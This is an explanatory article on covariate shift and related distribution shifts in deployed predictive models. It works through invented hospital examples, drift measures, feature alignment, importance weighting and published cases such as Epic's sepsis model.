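# Covariate shift in deployed predictive models and the alignment of features between training and deployment

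## What is covariate shift?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between training and deployment, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. It is one of several ways in which training and deployment data can differ, and such differences often reduce a model's accuracy. Feature alignment methods try to correct for them by transforming the inputs so that the two datasets have similar distributions. This can raise or lower accuracy depending on what has changed, so the kinds of change need exact definitions first.

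Suppose an intensive care unit in Boston builds a risk score from the records of past patients. The records contain each patient's blood pressure, creatinine, age and other features, also called covariates and written x. The label, y, is whether the patient died. A fitting procedure uses the records to find a function that turns x into a good estimate of the chance of death, and that function is the fitted model. The training distribution gives the probability of each combination of x and y among the Boston unit's patients. When a hospital elsewhere installs the score, its patients come from the deployment distribution. Papers often call these the source and target distributions.

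Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested a mortality score of this kind outside the hospital where it was trained. They measured how often it ranked a patient who died above one who survived, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Boston model scored 0.942 on Boston patients, but this figure was inflated because most of the test patients had also been in its training data. Without retraining, it scored 0.834 on a collection of US hospitals, 0.868 in Bern and 0.489 in Amsterdam. Retraining on local data raised the Amsterdam score above 0.95, so the records there did contain the information the model needed. Pardo and colleagues also checked that the units of measurement had not been confused. They point to differences in case mix (which patients a unit admits) and in measurement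 practice, two explanations that call for different remedies.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of patient features and death can be factored in two ways. One combines how common each kind of patient is with the risk of death for that kind. The other combines how common death is with the mix of patients among those who die and those who survive. Both factorizations are always valid. Naming a type of shift means claiming that one factor changed between training and deployment and the other stayed the same.

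Suppose the score uses a single feature, blood pressure, which is either low or normal, and the training hospital has 1,000 patients. Of the 200 patients with low pressure, 120 die, and of the 800 with normal pressure, 80 die. The model therefore predicts a 60% risk of death for patients with low pressure and a 10% risk for those with normal pressure. The table shows this hospital and four invented places where the score is then used.

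| Hospital | Low pressure, P(x) | Die if low, P(y\|x) | Die if normal, P(y\|x) | Die overall, P(y) | Low among deaths, P(x\|y) | Low among survivors, P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 86% | 31% |
| Label shift | 30% | 80% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Conditional shift | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 16% |
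| Changed monitors | 10% | 60% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The new hospital takes more emergencies, so half its patients arrive with low blood pressure, but a patient with a given reading has the same risk of dying as before. The overall death rate rises from 20% to 35%, but the score still gives the correct risk for each patient. In the essay collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the cancer risk of someone whose habits stay the same. Covariate shift becomes a problem when the model only approximates P(y|x), as nearly all models do.

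Label shift reverses the roles of x and y, so P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Here the new unit takes patients whom other wards could not save, so deaths double to 40%, but those who die look like those who died before. The score is now too low for everyone, but it is easy to correct if the new death rate is known. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of death are multiplied by the new overall odds (40 to 60) divided by the old (20 to 80), or 8/3. Odds of 60 to 40 therefore become 4 to 1, which gives the 80% in the table.

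Conditional shift means that P(y|x) changes. For example, if better treatment halves the death rate among patients with low blood pressure, the model's predicted risk of 60% is now twice the true rate. The distribution of inputs is the same as in training, so examining the inputs alone won't reveal the problem.

The last row matters most for feature alignment. The new hospital admits the same patients and treats them equally well, but its monitors read too high, so 100 of the 200 patients with low pressure register as normal. (The example assumes that these 100 are no more or less ill than the other 100.) The share of low readings falls, and the death rate among "normal" readings rises from 10% to 16%. Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed for the recorded values, although neither has changed for actual blood pressure. Storkey calls this domain shift and describes the recorded value as a distorted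 version, x = f(x₀), of a hidden true value x₀. The old model works again if the hospital undoes the distortion.

When one factor of the joint distribution changes and the other stays fixed, the reason is usually the direction of causation between features and label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates problems where the features determine the label, such as card fraud, from problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. It restricts covariate shift to the first kind and label shift to the second. Mortality prediction doesn't fit neatly into either, because low blood pressure contributes to patients' deaths and is also a symptom of other conditions that are killing them.

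### The term and its rivals

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In statistics, a covariate is an explanatory variable. Years later, at a workshop in Tokyo, Shun-ichi Amari asked why covariate shift had this name. Shimodaira, who was in the audience, recounts in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that he took the question as proof that the name was not self-explanatory.

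Usage has been inconsistent ever since. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found one, in a paper one of them had co-written, that requires P(y|x) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning. Clinical researchers call covariate shift "case-mix shift". Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and conditional shift is also called "concept shift" or "concept drift". But *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(x|y) with the class proportions fixed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, use "concept drift" for a change in the model's performance, whatever the cause. The "internal covariate shift" of *Batch Normalization* (2015) is a different idea, a change in the signals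 inside a neural network as its parameters change during training.

### Real changes mix the types

Covariate shift rarely occurs alone in real data. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) set out to correct only for covariate shift in a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart-attack patients. But the rate of cardiac arrests had also changed over the years, and they had to add a variable to account for it.

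Missing features are a common reason for the mixture. In the earlier example, 60% of patients with low pressure die. If half of them have sepsis, which nobody records, that figure could combine a 90% death rate among the septic patients with a 30% rate among the others. At a hospital with no septic patients, the death rate at a low reading would then be 30%, the same as in the conditional-shift row, even though treatment has not improved. If sepsis were among the features, this would be plain covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of changes in P(y|x) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, changes in P(x) prevail because people label a picture of a dog consistently wherever it comes from. Much of the research on adaptation has focused on images, so its results may not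 carry over to hospital records.

The type of shift also depends on the label. Pardo and colleagues had a second model that used the same variables to predict discharge within 48 hours. It scored 0.716 in Boston, but only 0.552 on the US collection and 0.570 in Bern, where the mortality model had held up well. They attribute the difference to physiology governing death everywhere, while discharge depends on how each hospital is organised. Moving between hospitals would then cause a conditional shift for discharge and a much smaller one for mortality. The Amsterdam results don't fit this pattern, since the discharge model did better there (0.651) than the mortality model.

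In general, an operator can't tell the types of shift apart before any outcomes arrive. In the label-shift hospital in the table, 30% of readings are low. A hospital with pure covariate shift could have the same share of low readings, and the inputs of the two would be indistinguishable, yet the right risk for a patient with low pressure is 80% in one and 60% in the other. In *SKADA-Bench*, a comparison of adaptation methods, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) note that each method typically corrects a specific type of shift and that in practice the type is often unknown. Identifying it takes information beyond the inputs, such as a few labels or knowledge of how the hospital takes its measurements.

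### Support

The support of a distribution is the region of feature space where it produces data. A shift that only changes how often inputs occur within the training support is much milder than one that introduces inputs from outside it.

*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* compares children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. Peritonitis affected 38% of the children in Regensburg and 64% in Düsseldorf. The median C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was 7 mg/l in Regensburg and 19 mg/l in Düsseldorf. But the middle half of the values ran from 1 to 31 mg/l in Regensburg and from 5 to 58 mg/l in Düsseldorf, so many patients at each hospital had values that were common at the other. Training data from Regensburg would therefore include many values near the Düsseldorf median, though proportionally fewer than training data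 from Düsseldorf.

Elayan and colleagues give the example of a model fitted on adults and used on children to illustrate case-mix shift. If the training data contain nobody under 18, they contain no evidence about P(y|x) for a child of six. Shai Ben-David argues in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that in such a case, the claim that P(y|x) is the same in both populations has no content. If every training patient survived and every deployment patient died, but the two groups occupy separate regions of feature space, a single rule that predicts survival in one region and death in the other fits both groups. The case therefore counts as covariate shift, even though nothing learned in the first region helps in the second. Transfer requires a further assumption, such as that risk changes roughly linearly with age.

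When a model uses many features, it is harder to say whether the training data cover a given deployment patient. A training set can include ten-year-olds and patients with a C-reactive protein of 200, but no ten-year-old with a C-reactive protein of 200. Deployment patients almost never match a training patient exactly, so the practical question is how similar the closest training patients are.

Artificial tests of covariate shift often leave out inputs that fall outside the support of the training data. *TAFFY* creates its shifts by picking a random centre in feature space and giving each row of data a weight that decays exponentially with its distance from the centre. Every weight is positive and no new rows are added, so these shifts change only how often inputs occur within the original support. Success on them doesn't show that a method can handle inputs outside that support.

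### How far apart are two distributions?

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. For a feature with a few possible values, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0.3 between the training hospital (20% low, 80% normal) and the covariate-shift hospital (50% low, 50% normal). Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores how far values have moved. If two distributions don't overlap, it is 1 whether the gap between them is one unit or a hundred.

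The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart feature values are. If one distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If every monitor in the new hospital reads 10 mmHg too high and nothing else differs, the distance is exactly 10 mmHg. Because the result depends on the features' units, people usually rescale the features first so that the one with the largest numbers doesn't dominate.

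Maximum mean discrepancy works through similarity. Choose a function k(x, x′), called a kernel, that is near 1 for two similar patients and near 0 for very different ones. Then compute

MMD² = (average k within the first group) + (average k within the second) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

If the groups come from the same distribution, patients resemble the other group as much as their own, and the terms cancel apart from sampling noise. The calculation needs only pairs of data points, so it is convenient with many features. The result depends on the kernel, so it means little on its own. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* applied the measure to a model that predicts which young canoeists will succeed as seniors. The three later cohorts had distances of 0.266, 0.239 and 0.473 from the training data. The most distant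 cohort also had the best precision-recall score, but with 21 to 44 athletes in each cohort, this is weak evidence.

When applied to features, all three measures compare only P(x). They therefore give a distance of zero between the training hospital and the conditional-shift hospital, even though the score is wrong by a factor of two for the second hospital's highest-risk patients.

### What an affine map does

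An affine map sends each point x to Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, is an affine map with one feature. With several features, the patients form a cloud of points. The vector b shifts the cloud without changing its shape. The matrix A can stretch it in some directions, squeeze it in others, rotate it or slant it. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, so an elliptical cloud remains elliptical. If the cloud has mean m and covariance matrix Σ (the table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), the new cloud has mean Am + b and covariance AΣAᵀ.

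Feature alignment is the natural tool for a change of measurement. Lalou and colleagues write such a shift as a map m for which the risk at reading x in deployment equals the risk at reading m(x) in training. For monitors that read 10 mmHg too high, m(x) = x − 10, which is an affine map Ax + b with A = 1 and b = −10. If a sensor has the wrong scale as well as the wrong zero, an affine map with a different A can still correct it. No map can correct a sensor that saturates and reports 150 for everything above 150, because all those values produce the same reading.

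An affine map also cannot change how many patients belong to each group. If one group contains a fifth of the patients and another contains four fifths, an invertible affine map can move and reshape the groups, but their shares stay the same. Importance weighting, which counts some training examples more heavily than others, changes those shares without changing any patient's features.

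## Why does a model get worse when its inputs change?

A model's risk is its average error over the cases it meets. Write r(x) for its expected error on cases with features x, and p(x) for how common such cases are in deployment. Then

deployment risk = ∫ r(x) p(x) dx

If there are only a few kinds of patient, the risk is the sum of the error on each kind, r(x), times that kind's share of patients. Covariate shift changes the shares but not r(x). The risk rises if deployment brings more of the cases the model handles badly, and falls if it brings fewer.

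When error means squared error, r(x) splits into two parts:

r(x) = (prediction − true average of y at x)² + variance of y at x

The squared difference is the model's own mistake. The variance is noise, which no model can remove without better features.

Noise alone can make a correct model look worse. With death counted as 1 and survival as 0, the mortality score from the hospital table predicts 0.6 for patients with low blood pressure, and 60% of them die. Its mistake for these patients is therefore zero, and the noise is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For patients with normal pressure, the noise is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The risk at the training hospital, where 20% of patients have low pressure, is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.120. At the covariate-shift hospital, where half the patients have low pressure, it is 0.165. The risk is more than a third higher even though the score gives the correct probability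 for every patient at both hospitals. The new patients are harder to predict, and no adaptation method can remove this increase. Adaptation can only reduce the model's mistakes, which have several causes.

### A model too simple for the whole range

If y = x² exactly, the least-squares line fitted to training inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1] is x − 1/6. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, both of which are 1/12, and it passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3). The line is 1/6 too low at both ends and 1/12 too high in the middle, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or 0.0056.

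Now use the same line on inputs spread uniformly over [1, 2]. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The mean squared error over the interval is 1.339, which is 241 times as large as before. P(y|x) has not changed at all. Nor are straight lines any worse suited to this interval, since the line 3x − 13/6 would again reach 1/180. The fitting procedure chose the best compromise for one set of inputs, and it is a bad compromise for another. (Sliding the new inputs back onto [0, 1] would make the error worse still.)

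The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside the training range. If deployment inputs fall only in [0.9, 1], the line's error is 0.015, almost three times the training error. If they fall in [0.7, 0.9], where the line crosses the curve, the error drops to 0.0013. More training data from [0, 1] would not help in either case, because x − 1/6 is already the best line for that interval. Importance weighting would reduce the error on [0.9, 1] by counting examples there much more heavily than the rest when fitting the line. The best line for [0.9, 1] has an error below one millionth.

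A model is correctly specified if it can represent the true relation. A quadratic is correctly specified here because the true relation is x². Three training points determine it completely, so its error is zero on [1, 2] and everywhere else. A correctly specified model can therefore stay accurate even outside the support of the training data. But the training data can't confirm that the model is correctly specified there, since a curve that follows x² up to 1 and then flattens would fit them equally well.

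### Too few examples in the right place

Noise in the training labels brings back some of the loss, even for a correctly specified model. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021), give an exact formula for ordinary linear regression. It assumes that the true relation is linear and that the features follow a normal distribution centred on zero. With m training examples, n features and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared mistake is

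σ² × n/(m − n − 1) × the average of (deployment variance ÷ training variance)

The average is over the main axes of the training data. A slope estimated from points that lie close together is uncertain, and this uncertainty affects a prediction more the further the new case lies from those points.

Suppose there are two features and 103 training examples, so that n/(m − n − 1) = 0.02. If nothing shifts, both variance ratios are 1 and the excess error is 0.02σ². Now suppose one feature had a variance of only 0.01 in training but has a variance of 1 in deployment. The ratios are then 1 and 100, their average is 50.5, and the excess error grows to 1.01σ², about as large as the noise. With 1,003 examples it would fall to about 0.1σ². This kind of loss shrinks as the training set grows, unlike the loss from fitting a straight line to x². By the same formula, a shift can also reduce the error,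 if deployment data vary less than training data along the poorly covered axis.

The formula applies only when there are more examples than features, but neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. For that case, Tripuraneni and colleagues studied a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. They let the numbers of examples, features and hidden units grow together, which allowed them to calculate the error exactly. In this model, a shift increases the error when it moves variance from directions that varied a lot in training to directions that varied little. Once the network has more hidden units than examples, adding more units never increases the error under shift.

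They also found that among such large networks, deployment error rises linearly with error on the training distribution. This matches an earlier observation they cite on photographs, where an extra percentage point of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set tends to come with 1.7 points on a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. The theory assumes that inputs are normally distributed, that labels are linear in the inputs apart from noise, and that the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, which standardising the features usually ensures. The longer version, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), drops the assumption about scale. The effect of a shift then depends on the details of the model, and the linear relation clearly fails for networks with fewer hidden units than examples.

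### Outside the training data

A more flexible model removes the straight line's errors inside the training range, but it can do worse outside it. A decision tree divides the input range into small intervals and predicts the average label in each. With enough data from [0, 1], it follows x² almost perfectly. For any input above 1, it predicts the average from the last interval, which is close to 1. Its mean squared error on [1, 2] is 2.53, nearly twice that of the line, even though it would have had a much lower error than the line on held-out data from [0, 1].

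Outside the range of its training data, a model's accuracy depends on whether the true relation between inputs and label continues as the model's predictions do. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained standard classifiers on 20,000 simulated points, then moved, stretched or rotated the distribution of the inputs while keeping the rule for the labels. With two features, random forests (averages of many decision trees) lost only 0.1% to 2.08% of their performance, even when the inputs moved by three standard deviations. But those large moves were along a feature that stops affecting the label once it is positive, so a forest that repeats its last value still predicts correctly. With four features, most losses exceeded 25%, which Bayram and Ahmed attribute mainly to the complexity of the rule. One of their four-feature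 rules is a sine wave, which keeps oscillating where the model has no training data to learn from.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data because of circumstances that may not hold elsewhere. The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software, used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so an order is good evidence that sepsis will appear in the records, but it is also evidence that the doctors already know about it. How strongly an order predicts sepsis depends on how readily local doctors prescribe antibiotics, so if prescribing habits differ between hospitals, P(y|x) does too.

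Shortcuts can also fail under pure covariate shift. Suppose that fever and antibiotic orders nearly always occur together in training. The training data then provide little evidence about which one matters, and the model can rely on either without losing accuracy. In the regression formula, the direction in which the two features differ has almost no training variance. If a new hospital has many patients with one and not the other, the variance ratio in that direction becomes very large. Testing at the training hospital does not reveal the problem in either case.

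### Losses in deployed models

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known case of a clinical model that performed worse in use than its vendor had reported. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUC is the same ranking score used for the Boston mortality model. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but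 missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

The two AUCs describe predictions of different labels, so the whole gap should not be attributed to distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

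Later evidence separates the effect of the hospital from the effect of how sepsis is defined. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network, a spread that differences in study design can't explain. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, while the two with the highest AUCs had rates below 5%.

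The loss also varies between models from the same vendor. Epic reported a score of 0.80 for its patient deterioration index, and outside tests found 0.79. Scores fell from 0.73 to 0.70 for the readmission model, from 0.89 to 0.76 for the end-of-life index, and from 0.77 to 0.62 for the missed-appointment model. Some of the outside tests used special groups, such as cancer patients or people with HIV, so part of these gaps comes from a deliberate change of population.

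Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It scored 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. At every site it did better than the old model, which ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The study can't show how much the tuning contributed, because the new model is also a different kind of model and no site ran it untuned.

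The differences that remain after tuning seem to come more from harder patients than from a model fitted to the wrong range of inputs. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centres, which have sicker patients and more sepsis that begins during the stay. That sepsis is harder to predict than sepsis already present at admission. The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or get far too many alerts, even if the model ranked its patients well.

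How predictions are counted affects a model's measured performance as much as where the model is tested. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, the AUC was 0.86 when each hospitalisation counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Comparing the vendor's per-patient figure with the ward's per-prediction figure will therefore show a large drop even if nothing has shifted.

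Inputs from industrial sensors drift gradually. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) analyses a model left unchanged during such drift. Changes in the model's output can make its risk fluctuate, by an amount that depends on how fast the inputs move and how steeply the output changes in the direction they move. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of drift along directions in which its output is nearly flat. Landers tested this on data from a gas-sensor array, with 128 features recorded in ten successive batches. In all ten comparisons, training the model to be flatter along four drift directions estimated before deployment worked better than flattening it along random directions. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the model's sensitivity and the distance between the datasets to bound the change in risk when a retrained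 model replaces an old one.

### How to divide a drop between its causes

Once some outcomes have arrived from deployment, an operator can estimate how much of a drop comes from P(x) and how much from P(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the standard method. The obstacle is support. To measure a change in P(y|x), one has to compare the model's error on the same kind of case in both places, and some kinds of case occur in only one of them. They therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution S, concentrated on the cases that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the training and deployment densities, its density is proportional to

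p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is small wherever either density is small. Write r_P(x) for the model's error at x under the training relation between x and y, and r_Q(x) for its error under the deployment relation. The rise in risk is then the sum of three differences:

- **Harder cases:** the average of r_P over S, minus its average over the training data.
- **Changed relation:** the average over S of r_Q − r_P.
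- **New cases:** the average of r_Q over the deployment data, minus its average over S.

The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms sum to exactly the deployment risk minus the training risk. The terms for harder and new cases together give the part of this difference due to the change in P(x), and the term for the changed relation gives the part due to the change in P(y|x).

No sample from S is available, but reweighting the existing data can approximate one. The analyst trains a classifier to predict from the features alone whether a case comes from training or deployment, and corrects for any difference in the sizes of the datasets. Each training case is then weighted by the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the estimated probability that it came from training. Cases that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct dataset therefore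 get little weight. The weighted averages of the model's errors give the missing terms. The method needs some outcomes, though far fewer than retraining does. Estimating accuracy without any outcomes is harder.

The calculation takes a few lines when there is one feature and the probabilities are known. The table applies it to the invented hospitals, using the squared error of the mortality score.

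| Hospital | Risk | Rise over training | Share of P(x) | Share of P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.120 | – | – | – |
| Covariate shift | 0.165 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Label shift | 0.195 | 0.075 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| Conditional shift | 0.132 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Changed monitors | 0.145 | 0.025 | −0.013 | 0.038 |

In the table, the risk rises almost four times as much at the covariate-shift hospital, where the score is perfectly accurate, as at the conditional-shift hospital, where the score is wrong by a factor of two for some patients. The size of a drop in performance is therefore a poor guide to how much a better model could recover.

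At the hospital with changed monitors, the change in P(y|x) accounts for more than the entire rise in the model's risk. The change in P(x) lowers the risk, because fewer patients' readings fall in the low group, where outcomes are hardest to predict. Yet correcting the readings would repair the score. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among the causes of a shift in P(y|x), but the decomposition works on the recorded features, so it can't distinguish a faulty monitor from a new treatment. The relative sizes of the two shares therefore don't show whether feature alignment would help.

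Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. In each test they knew what had changed:

- **A missing feature.** They trained a model in West Virginia without data on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to P(y|x). Adding education to the features raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no training data from Maryland.
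- **An unseen group.** They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it reached 66% on the general population. Most of the loss came from new cases. Retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
- **An under-represented group.** They trained a model on people of all ages but with too many young ones, and it reached 69%. More of the loss now came from harder cases, which the training data did include. Reweighting the data was enough to raise accuracy to 80%.

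As Cai and colleagues say, the line between harder and new cases is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the choice of S. They reached much the same conclusions with other reasonable choices.

### Which share dominates in tabular data?

Two collections of tabular tasks with distribution shifts appeared in 2023. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. One task is to predict whether low-income people have health insurance, and the shift is in whether they have a disability. Disabled people are less likely to answer some surveys, so training data can easily include too few of them.

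The other collection, WhyShift, applies the decomposition on a large scale. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses census, taxi and traffic-accident data to test models in a different place or period from the one they were trained on. It tests 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, more than 86,000 models in all, and decomposes the drop in performance for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column of the table shows how well a straight line fitted to all the models predicts deployment accuracy from training accuracy, from 0 (no fit) to 1 (a perfect fit).

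| Shift | Label | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of P(y\|x) | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved home within a year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
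| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changes in P(y|x) dominate in all the moves between places. Liu and colleagues report 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and in 87% of them (80% according to their introduction) changes in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss. Changes in P(x) dominate only in the move from 2010 to 2017 and in the shift by age. Liu and colleagues created the age shift by changing the proportions of young and old people within California, because they wanted an example of strong covariate shift and the natural data had none.

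The last column agrees with the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which predicts a straight line under covariate shift. The fit is good in the two rows where P(x) dominates and poor in the others. If only the mix of cases will change, it makes sense to pick the model that does best on the training distribution. If P(y|x) will change as well, that ranking may be almost no guide to performance after the change, as in the move from California to Oregon. Methods designed for robustness did not solve this problem either. Combinations of decision trees usually had the highest accuracy after the move because they started from a higher level, but they lost as much accuracy as other models.

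Liu and colleagues tested in one case whether a missing feature caused the decline. The income model from California did worst in Puerto Rico on college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the team added each person's English proficiency from the census. The performance loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature brought no significant improvement when the model moved from California to South Dakota, so the operator has to know something about the particular place to judge which features will help.

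These results come from economic and transport data, and the 169 pairs share a handful of starting points, so the 87% figure does not necessarily apply to hospitals or factories. The causes may differ there too, because measurement methods can vary much more across hospital laboratories and industrial sensors than in the census, where the questions are much the same everywhere.

Cai and colleagues also used the decomposition to find out why a feature alignment method, DANN, had failed. The task was to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. DANN trains a neural network so that its internal features look alike for both sets of images. It reduced the loss due to differences in the distribution of those features, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels grew much larger. The aligned network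 was no more accurate on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

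## When does moving the features correct the predictions?

Any remedy for a shift assumes something about how features relate to labels, as DANN's failure on the satellite images illustrates. Importance weighting is the right correction if P(y|x) has stayed the same. A feature map, which changes the features themselves, is the right correction if a reading of x in deployment means what the reading m(x) meant in training.

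### Changing how much each example counts

Unlabelled deployment data show how common each kind of input has become. Importance weighting uses them to give each training example the weight

w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_train(x)

where p_dep and p_train are the deployment and training densities. With r(x) again the model's expected error at x, the deployment risk becomes

∫ r(x) p_dep(x) dx = ∫ r(x) w(x) p_train(x) dx

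The right side is an average over the training distribution, where labels exist, so a fitting procedure can minimise it. The equation holds only if r(x) is the same in training and deployment, so P(y|x) must not change.

At the covariate-shift hospital in the earlier table, half the patients have low blood pressure, compared with a fifth in training. Each of the 200 training patients with low pressure gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5, and each of the 800 others gets 50/80 = 0.625, so each group has a total weight of 500. The weights do not change the mortality score, because it already gives the correct risk for each group. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, show that this holds for any correctly specified linear regression. The weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same coefficients, and weighting mostly adds noise. It helps when the model is too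 simple to fit the whole range, like the straight line fitted to x².

The noise comes from relying on fewer examples. The effective sample size measures it:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 1,000 training patients, the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,562.5 = 640, so a weighted average over all of them is about as precise as a plain average over 640 patients from the new hospital. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding a feature cannot raise the share of the sample that remains effective as the sample grows. Adding one usually lowers that share. If ten independent features had each shifted as much as blood pressure, the share would be 0.64 to the tenth power, or 1.2%, and the 1,000 patients would have an effective sample size of 12.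 A known bound on the gap between weighted training error and deployment error grows with one over the square root of this share, so it would be about nine times as wide as without any shift.

Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend selecting features before weighting. But if the discarded features affect the outcome, a shift in them becomes a change in P(y|x), as with the unrecorded sepsis cases, and weighting cannot correct that.

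Weighting also requires training data wherever deployment data occur. If a model is trained on inputs in [0, 1] and deployed on inputs in [1, 2], every training example has a weight of zero, which leaves no data to fit the model. If the deployment inputs covered [0.5, 1.5], the weights would correct for the half inside the training range but give no information about the rest.

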